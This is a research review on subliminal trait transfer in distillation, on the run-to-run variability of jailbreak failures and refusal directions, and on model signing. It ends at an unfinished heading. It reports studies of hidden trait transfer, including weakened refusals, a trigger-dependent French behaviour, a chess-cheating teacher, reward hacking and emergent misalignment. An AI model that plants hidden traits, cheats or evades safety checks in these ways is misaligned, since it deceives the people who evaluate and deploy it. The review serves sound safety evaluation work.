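Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up teacher traits that its training data do not show, and several other groups have repeated the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt and trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

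Training on any numbers might change a model's answers about animals, so researchers also train a control student on numbers that the same model generated without a prompt stating a preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) replicated the test and extended it from animals to actors and politicians. A control student based on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher's prompt said it loved Trump named him in about 78%. Students also picked up preferences from lists of chess moves, though usually more weakly.

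The control separates this effect from the ordinary loss of safety in distillation, which can happen whatever the teacher's traits are. In subliminal learning, how the student changes depends on the teacher's trait.

### Why a shared starting point helps

The usual explanation starts from the teacher and student having been the same model until something changed the teacher. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on the inputs the student trains on. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd.

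Suppose training reduces half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

Δ = η Jᵀ(Jd) = η JᵀJd.

The product of this change with d is

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never has a component pointing away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Soft-label distillation puts another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the result still can't be negative.

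This argument about weights extends to the trait if the teacher acquired its preference for owls through one small step of gradient descent on a loss that was high when it failed to name owls. Then d points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and any small step by the student whose dot product with d is positive lowers it for the student too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a teacher and student that start from the same weights and take a single step.

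A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its number output is a + b and its owl output is a. The teacher's a starts 0.1 higher than the student's and b is the same, so both of the teacher's outputs are 0.1 higher. The student is trained to match only the number output, for which J is the row (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and its owl output has risen by 0.05, although the teacher's owl output was not in the training data. If the student had a different internal arrangement, with an owl output of b − a, the same step would leave that output unchanged.

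*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof covers only a student's first step, when the teacher's parameters are still close to the student's. The proof doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. Even the first step may not move the student toward the teacher if the trait doesn't affect the outputs that the student imitates.

Even so, the effect can survive many steps. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues using a small network with ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher was trained to classify digits, but its spare outputs were not trained directly. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It could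 then classify digits, although it had never seen a digit or a label.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt about loving an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Adding the student's shift to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the numbers gave it the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference.

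This account also suggests why a student from another family might learn little. A direction that means "loves owls" also affects the numbers a model produces, and the effect differs between models. Blank and colleagues found that adding the equivalent direction from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the Qwen teacher's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded that the student and teacher must share a starting point, because the student must link biases to changes in the numbers as the teacher does.

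The derivation shows that a shared start is enough for one small step to help, but not that it is necessary. A student with a different start might learn the trait in some other way.

### Students that did not share the teacher's start

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with thousands of students in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). Their main experiments used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, and then trained students on number sequences that the teacher generated. Teacher and student shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both, or neither. The team found that the PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so it trained two replacements.

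A run counted as showing transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. This test can detect an effect that appears in only a minority of students. The table shows gains in percentage points over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
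| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

When both starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control. Chance alone would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point. Sharing one still made a large difference in Pythia, so the derivation may well explain why transfer is so much stronger within one model.

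Individual results vary widely around the medians. The largest gain between models that shared neither starting weights nor pretraining text was 61.1 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ordinary writing, which a company would notice and avoid. Training barely affected the OLMo models' writing, yet 37% of students still beat every control when both starting weights and pretraining text differed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. OLMo pairs that shared only their starting weights did no better, so any advantage from shared starting weights may not survive pretraining on different text.

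Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with soft labels. They had the student continue ordinary passages of text, removed any that mentioned the animal, and had the teacher score the rest. Every student in the main comparison moved towards the teacher's animal, and those that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. In a wider set of 30 pairings between different models, including some from the Qwen family, 26 showed transfer. In 13 of the 30, transfer was stronger from the other model's teacher than from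 a teacher built from the student's own model.

These soft-label results are weaker evidence against the shared-start explanation than they appear. The text never mentions bears, but a teacher that favors bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and a soft-label student is trained on those probabilities. When the team kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 tokens for animal names, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained between the 160-million-weight Pythia and a larger one. The trait was therefore visible in the training signal, though not in the text an inspector would read.

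### How fragile is the effect?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model's frozen weights. The weights are arranged in grids, and a LoRA adapter changes each grid by adding the product of two thinner grids, whose width is the adapter's rank. For a 3,584 by 3,584 grid, full fine-tuning can change all 12.8 million weights separately, while a rank-8 adapter sets the change with 57,344 numbers and a rank-1 adapter with 7,168.

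Nief and colleagues found that students picked up the teacher's traits most strongly at intermediate LoRA ranks, less at low and high ranks, and not at all under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. If so, a company could avoid it by training all the student's weights.

Feng and colleagues attributed the weak transfer at low ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank, since low ranks need a much higher one. When they chose the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, fully fine-tuned students and students at every rank they tested acquired the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia, and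 *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated more pictures of cats.

Full fine-tuning may need more data to pass on a trait because a student that can change freely can memorise a small set of sequences. A student with few adjustable numbers, or with too many sequences to memorise, would have to find a simple change that accounts for most of them, which could be a liking for cats. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Full fine-tuning is therefore a poor safeguard against picking up traits when a company trains a student on a million answers.

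The two groups' results are closer when the learning rate is chosen in the usual way. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rates that produced the most transfer, whereas a developer would normally pick the rate at which the trained model best predicts sequences held back from training. When they used the developer's method, students still picked up preferences for cats and dolphins at low ranks, but barely picked up those for owls and dogs at any rank.

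How often a student shows the trait also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 13.0% of the time with no system prompt. An evaluator who tested it only without a system prompt would have missed almost all of the effect.

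In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen showed the largest effect and Google's Gemma a smaller one. Ministral, a model with 8 billion weights, showed almost no effect for any trait. Some of Qwen's results went the wrong way, with students of elephant-loving teachers naming elephants less often than the control did. The researchers hope that whatever protects Ministral can be identified and copied. That may be premature, because they tested it with one rank and one learning rate, and other models have gone from almost no transfer to strong transfer when those settings changed.

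A test can also miss transfer by looking for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. Training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Ranking the 30 answers at random would produce this result about 97% of the time, so there was some transfer of the exact trait, but checking for that trait alone is unreliable. The extra gains went mainly to related answers in all 30 conditions they tested.

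### Ten generations of students

A student's outputs can be used to train another student, and so on down a chain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed three such chains for ten generations. The first teacher in each chain was trained on text about loving owls. Each later model was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor.

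All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. More than half of the decline came in the first generation, and it slowed after that, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually vanish.

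When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. Yet on every question, their internal activity was still shifted in the direction that distinguished the owl-loving teachers from the original model. To test whether this shift could affect answers, the researchers measured how each student's activity differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original model. Without a system prompt, the altered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers.

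This is good evidence that a student can have a trait even when it scores zero on a behavioural test for it. The result is harder to turn into a method for finding unknown traits, because the researchers built their probe from teachers they knew loved owls. They also chose two of the three lines because those teachers produced many usable number sequences, so the rates of decline may not be typical. In a fourth line, the teacher wrote so much text among its numbers that the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out.

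### Beyond favourite animals

A hospital has little reason to care about its model's favourite animal. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied a trait that does matter, the willingness to answer harmful requests. They weakened a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity, collected its answers to as many as 1,000 harmless prompts and trained students of the same model on them. The share of the teacher's change that passed to the student is

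τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate),

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. At the strongest setting for Qwen, this was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. For a Llama model it was 0.32, but 19% of that teacher's own answers to the harmful requests were garbled. When the Llama teacher was less badly damaged and gave unsafe answers to 45% of requests, its student did so for only 5%.

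Vo and colleagues note that nobody filtered the answers in this study for signs of the trait, as researchers do with number sequences, so a reader might have noticed something in their tone. The study still shows that a company can train a student on answers to only harmless questions and end up with a model that complies with most harmful requests.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student. In each experiment, the teacher and student came from the same model, which had between 9 and 35 billion weights.

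| What the teacher did | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters in a list of words | 95.2% correct | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the question contained a woman's name | Trained to do so | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with a man's name |
| Tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly | Every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

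The letter-counting student trained on answers to ordinary instructions, and the other two on number sequences. The French example is especially relevant to safety because the student learned when to behave differently as well as what to do, so a tester who never used a woman's name would have missed the behavior.

Unlike the company's student, the students in the French and chess experiments had soft labels for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. A soft-label student explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A hard-label student explained none of it, although it learned to answer in the right format. Feng and colleagues repeated the French experiment with full fine-tuning, and the student did not pick up the habit at any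 learning rate tested.

Most of the other evidence concerns simple preferences in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Cloud and colleagues did find strong effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI did not reveal how its service trained them and no longer offers the service. None of these studies has shown a subtle form of misalignment, such as a secret loyalty to one company, passing to a student. Dubiński and colleagues used stand-ins because such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably.

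### Judging a student by its data, or a teacher by its behaviour

Inspecting the data can fail to reveal a trait even when the inspector knows what to look for. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from control sequences. Given one of each, it would have picked the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better classifier might do better, but a company usually wouldn't know which trait to look for.

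An inspector can find more clues in ordinary text. Earlier researchers had used an AI judge to remove even subtle references to Catholicism from a set of answers by a teacher that loved it. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained words such as "reverence" or "discernment". When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. Careful filtering is therefore worth doing, even though it did not remove the whole effect.

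In some training, the student reads only its own writing, so there is no teacher's text to inspect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model scored the lists for reward. The students never saw any text from the judge, yet they moved towards its favourite animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animals by several percent, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from another model family.

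Testing the teacher also has limits, because even a correct measure of its trait may not show how much of it a student will pick up. Tang and colleagues gave several soft-label teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Teachers whose documents had the statements about bears at the start showed about the same measured preference as those whose documents had them at the end, but passed on much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger and the transfer weaker. The teachers must have differed in their weights, so this is consistent with history adding no information once the present computation is fully known. But asking the teachers about their favourite animal did not reveal the difference, while their training records offered a clue.

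Kim and Choi found a similar gap in judges. Some of their judges learned a preference from comparisons that named both animals and applied it correctly to new comparisons. But this preference affected their scores for the students' syllables and numbers only a quarter to two-fifths as much as the original judges' preferences did.

Transfer also depends on the student's own training history. Tang and colleagues paired many checkpoints from the same pretraining runs as teacher and student. Some checkpoints were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, and others showed the opposite pattern. So a laboratory that distils its teacher into one student and finds no transfer has learned little about what the teacher would pass on to a different student.

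The company with a million answers should find out whether its student and the teacher began as the same model, because the largest effects occur when they did. It can also train a second copy of the student on another model's answers to the same questions, repeat both trainings with several seeds, and compare how often the two students disclose records under the prompts that hospitals will use. A consistent difference would have to come from the answers, even if nobody could find the cause by reading them.

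## Does a second training run of the same recipe inherit the evidence?

Suppose the laboratory that lost its model's files retrains the model with the same data and settings. The new model is neither a copy of the original nor its student, so the original's test results apply to it only if the recipe determines the behaviour that the tests measured. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same jailbreaks as the first.

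### 150 models from 25 recipes

Their base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models for comparing sets of training data. It covers 25 data recipes, which differ in the sources, filtering and mix of their text. For each recipe there are three models with a billion weights each. These differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

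Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested all 150 models on 3,212 harmful jailbreak prompts, drawing 20 responses per prompt from each, almost ten million in all. They used a judge model called WildGuard to identify refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its 20 responses that weren't refusals, so 13 refusals meant a failure rate of 35%.

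Some pairs of these models share a pretraining run and differ only in the order of their safety training. Other pairs come from separate runs of one recipe, like the laboratory's original model and its replacement. The rest come from different recipes and share only their architecture, training settings and safety training. If the data and the safety training determined which jailbreaks work, the jailbreak results for two models from separate runs of one recipe would match about as closely as those for two models built on a single run.

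### Correcting for chance

Even two identical models would get slightly different scores. A model that fails on a prompt exactly half the time fails in 10 of 20 responses on average, but 8 or 12 would be unsurprising. This noise lowers the correlation between any two models' failure rates. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a formula that Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

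r is the ordinary correlation between the two models' failure rates across all the prompts. The reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's rates would correlate with rates from 20 fresh responses per prompt by the same model. The researchers estimated each reliability by correlating the rates from the model's odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the rates from all 20 responses is 2h / (1 + h).

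In twelve models trained on one recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Dividing the ordinary correlation between two models by this figure gives a corrected correlation, which would be 1 if their true failure rates rose and fell together exactly. The corrected correlation was 0.984 for models that shared a run (0.930 before correction) and 0.811 for models from separate runs (0.767 before correction).

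### Which jailbreaks work

The table gives results for all 25 recipes. A reliable failure is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. The last column shows how often two attack methods switched order on the second model when one had beaten the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | First model's reliable failures that the second shares | Order of attacks reversed |
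|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032. A second run of the same recipe was therefore only slightly more similar to the first than a model trained on different data was. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for every recipe.

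Much of the 0.811 correlation reflects the prompts themselves, because nearly every model resists the weakest attacks and fails on the strongest. Chang and colleagues took 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 attack methods with 300 requests, estimated how strong each method and each request was against a given model, and subtracted both effects. What remained still correlated at nearly 0.95 between models from the same run, but at only 0.42 between separate runs of one recipe and 0.37 between different recipes.

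WildGuard could have inflated these differences by making the same mistake on near-identical responses from two models from the same run. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Before any correction for noise, sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.156 with their labels and by 0.203 with WildGuard's, so WildGuard may exaggerate the effect but doesn't create it. The effect was about the same size when the researchers replaced the safety data with other publicly available safety data.

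Most of the disagreement between runs is a matter of degree. Complete reversals, where one model fails at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten, occurred on only about 0.2% of prompts, or roughly seven prompts per pair of models. The 10% of prompts that most often made one model fail made a second run of the same recipe fail 93% as often as the first, so an attacker who knew the original well would have a good start against the replacement.

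These small differences, spread over thousands of prompts, are enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched every remaining model to the reference whose failure rates correlated best with its own. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method was much less accurate at identifying the recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run, succeeding in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

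### The same seed, run again

To test whether the seed explains all this, Chang and colleagues trained one of the DataDecide models twice more with its original seed. The seed fixes everything the developer chooses to randomize in a run, so both reruns started from exactly the same weights as the original and used the same data in the same order.

After the same safety training, models from the three runs with a common seed had an average correlation of 0.844. That is closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a run. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, these runs agreed less than runs with different seeds.

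The cause is probably rounding, which can differ between two training runs as it can between two servers. When the researchers compared runs step by step, most of the weight matrices already differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of training, 69,369 steps later, a rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

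Two further runs each combined the starting weights of one DataDecide model with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only starting weights, 0.822 between runs that shared only data order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. Yet *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's starting weights leave a trace that stays detectable throughout training. The two findings are compatible because a trace can be strong enough to identify a model's starting weights without much affecting which jailbreaks work.

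### How often a model fails

Two models can fail on different prompts and still fail equally often. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rate over all the jailbreaks. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this average across the 150 models, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. The recipe therefore matters much more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on.

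The exact split is uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the recipe's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. The split also depends on the judge model. When Qwen3Guard scored the same responses instead of WildGuard, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. WildGuard's labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, but the researchers' own check of those labels suggested about 28%, because WildGuard often mislabeled refusals as compliance. With either judge, though, sharing a run made two models fail on more similar prompts.

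### What a tester of one checkpoint can conclude

Measured by WildGuard, the recipes' average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Runs of one recipe varied around its average by 2.7 points, and repeated safety training of one run added 2.1. A single model therefore typically differs from its recipe's average by

√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points,

which is about as much as the recipes differ from one another.

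Suppose a tester finds that one checkpoint fails on 50% of jailbreaks. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the recipe's average probably lies between 43% and 57%. The replacement model is harder to predict because it will also differ from that average by chance. Two models of one recipe typically differ by √2 × 3.4, or about 4.8 points, so the tester should expect the replacement to fail on between about 40% and 60%. This is useful evidence if the hospital's limit is 80%, but not if it is 52%.

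Comparing two recipes by testing one model of each is even riskier. Chang and colleagues found that in 23.4% of such comparisons, the recipe that looked safer had the higher average failure rate across all six of its models. Even when the recipes were at least two points apart, 14.8% of comparisons favored the wrong one. A developer who switches to a new web-text filter because one model trained with it resisted more jailbreaks may be responding to a lucky training run.

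Three pretraining runs, each safety-trained once, reduce the error to about 2 points, but reaching 1 point takes around 12 runs. Repeating only the safety training takes roughly 30 processor-hours, compared with 745 for a pretraining run, but it reduces the error less. Safety-training one pretraining run four separate times leaves an error of 2.9 points, because all four models share whatever was unusual about that run.

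Claims about particular jailbreaks need more caution. The published figures imply that a typical model failed reliably on about 22% of the prompts. A prompt that reliably broke the original has a 61% chance of reliably breaking the replacement, compared with 22% for a prompt chosen at random. But a laboratory that repaired only the original's reliable failures would miss about 39% of the replacement's. The most effective attack method changes even more often. It was the same for two runs of one recipe in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% for models that shared a run.

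Some failures seem to come from the recipe, or from something more general such as the safety training. Across the twelve models trained with one recipe, 4.7% of prompts reliably broke every model, and another 6.7% broke none of them more than one time in ten. A tester with a single checkpoint can't tell which of that checkpoint's failures other runs of the recipe would share.

### A similar mechanism in a different place

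If the two runs refuse requests through the same internal mechanism, an evaluator might hope to reuse what she learned about it from the original. In three runs of one recipe, Chang and colleagues looked for the direction in each model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction raised the models' average compliance with plainly harmful requests from 26% to 94%, so refusal depends heavily on it in every run.

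The direction itself did not carry over. Its average similarity was 0.95 between models from the same run but −0.02, or almost none, between models from separate runs. Removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect until the researchers fitted a rotation to line up the two models' activity. Removing it then had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction. For some models, this alignment seems to have relied on the chat-template tokens that every prompt contains.

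They also measured how far each prompt pushed a model's activity along its refusal direction, then replaced each model's amounts with those from a different run on the same prompts. This moved the edited model's pattern of failures about halfway towards the other run's, where the full distance would mean agreeing as closely as models from the same run do. When they assigned the amounts to the wrong prompts, the two patterns moved further apart. So the two runs refuse by a similar mechanism, but a given jailbreak can trigger it strongly in one and weakly in the other.

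An evaluator can therefore expect to find a refusal direction in the replacement, which saves her some searching. She can't use the original's direction to monitor the replacement, and she can't infer from the original which prompts will fail to trigger the replacement's direction.

### Fine-tuning seeds and other traits

The order of the safety training made little difference to which jailbreaks worked in this study, but a later stage of training can add more random variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary instructions from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds and gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of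 the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Random sampling of the models' answers may explain part of this difference, since a single model's score also varied when the test was repeated.

The main result, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. A finding about a procedure can therefore be safe to generalise when the effect is large, even though one model's exact score is not.

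The same is true of some, but not all, traits in much larger models. Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, using two fine-tuning seeds for each. Two models, both above 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds, and seven with neither. The other three showed a statistically significant effect with only one seed. For example, a 70-billion-weight Llama model lost 2.06 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 0.99 with the other. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, though it may be a weaker form of the same effect that the test was too small to confirm. A developer who had tried only that seed would probably have reported that the model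 was not susceptible.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found similar variation in human-like reasoning biases. Some biases were close to zero with one fine-tuning seed and much stronger with another, although averaging three seeds recovered the general pattern. In reinforcement learning, even the direction of an effect can change between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depended on its written reasoning, which matters when people monitor a model by reading that reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three that rewarded faithful reasoning scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Scores varied more between runs than between the two rewards, so a comparison of one run of each could have favored either reward.

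For claims about a training method, the number of runs matters more than the number of answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that had learned to cheat for rewards, notes that pooling answers from several runs can understate how much the runs vary. It therefore also reduced each run to a single score and compared four or five runs per method. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If two methods with five runs each did not differ, the probability that every run of one would score higher than every run of the other is 2 in 252, or 0.8%, and adding test questions cannot lower it.

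Fine-tuning can also reveal differences between pretraining runs that looked equivalent. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 runs that differed only in their pretraining seed and reached a similar pretraining loss. After the same fine-tuning, most did well on examples like those they had trained on. But 216 showed no detectable ability to generalise to a different kind of example, while three got at least 40% of those right. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except for borderline runs. If the hospital fine-tunes the laboratory's replacement just as it fine-tuned the original, it may get a worse result even though the two models scored alike before fine-tuning.

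A small recorded difference in training can have a delayed effect too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took copies of one partly trained model and gave each a different final batch of pretraining text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. All the copies then went through the same stages of post-training. They refused alike after the first stage but differently after the next. An evaluator could have seen from the training records that the copies had been trained differently, but the records for two runs of one recipe would look the same.

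### Would larger models differ less?

Chang and colleagues' largest models have a billion weights, far fewer than commercial models, and their safety training did not include reinforcement learning. In their results, the advantage of sharing a run shows no clear trend with model size. It was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, but with Qwen3Guard as the judge, it was larger at a billion than at 150 million.

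*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token predictions across runs with different seeds, using models with 14 to 410 million weights. The predictions grew more alike at first, while the models were learning how common each word is, then diverged sharply as the models began to use context. After that they slowly converged again, faster in larger models, but never in the smallest. *PolyPythias*, which supplied these models, found that training went much the same way in most of its fifty runs, though a few were outliers.

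These results give some reason to expect large models to agree more, but mainly on ordinary text. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs agreed most on frequent words, and that they disagreed more on rare words at the end of training than at the start. Jailbreaks are unusual text, so agreement on common words is weak evidence that two runs will respond similarly to a jailbreak.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated how fast disagreement shrinks. For a model with N weights, they found that

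disagreement ∝ N^(−γ),

with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore removes only 17% to 37% of the disagreement. For the DataDecide models, γ was about 0.16, so if the trend held all the way to a trillion weights, runs would still disagree about a third as much as they do at a billion. That is a long extrapolation, and nobody knows whether disagreement about jailbreaks shrinks at the same rate.

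Their results also suggest that the laboratory would probably have gotten a more similar replacement if it had kept a checkpoint from halfway through training and resumed from there. In small models, two runs that shared the first half of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders disagreed about 63% less than fully separate runs.

Repeating Chang and colleagues' experiment with larger models would be expensive but possible. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with 7 billion weights whose training differed only in the starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each model took about 15,000 processor-hours to train. Until someone gives a set of models like these the same safety training and compares their failures, a developer of a large model has no good estimate of how much its jailbreak results would vary between training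 runs.

### One kind of history, different dispositions

A recipe describes a type of history that many runs can share, while each run is a particular history. The laboratory's original model and its replacement have the same type of history, since both learned from the same data and the same safety training rewarded both for refusing harmful requests. On a history-based theory, both have the function of refusing such requests, and on Simion and Kelp's account, both have the same obligation to refuse them. Yet a jailbreak that the original usually refuses may often succeed against the replacement. Their shared type of history may settle what both models are supposed to do, but it doesn't determine how well each does it.

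Someone who thinks that history determines a model's dispositions could reply that the relevant history is the history of the particular training run. But the reruns used the same recipe, seed, starting weights and data order, and the models still failed on different prompts. A complete history would therefore have to include how the processors rounded their sums at each of 69,369 steps, which no training record contains.

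If a laboratory did control all of that, a rerun would produce exactly the same weights, and the original's test results would apply to it as they would to any copy.

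## What must be shown before evidence about one model is used for another?

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a model and says it is a lightly adapted version of one that a laboratory has already tested. The hospital needs to know whether this is true and, if it is, which of the laboratory's tests to repeat. Researchers have developed several ways to check where a model came from, and regulators have begun to write rules about when a developer can rely on an assessment of another model.

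### Hashes and signatures

An exact copy is the easiest case, because the hospital can compare its file's hash with the one the laboratory published. The hospital also needs to know that the published hash came from the laboratory, since a forger could alter the model and publish a new hash to match. The laboratory can prove this with a digital signature, which it makes from the hash using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret key.

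*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard for doing this. The signer lists the hash of every file in a bundle and signs the whole list once. The bundle can include settings and datasets as well as weights, so the hospital would also notice if somebody had changed a settings file. NVIDIA reports that it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

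A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not how the publisher trained the model. A hash mismatch is even less informative, because the hash changes if someone saves the same weights in a different format or trains the model for a single further step. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add facts such as the sources of the training data, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind. But if a developer signs a false statement about its training data, the signature only proves who made the statement.

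### Do two models agree too often?

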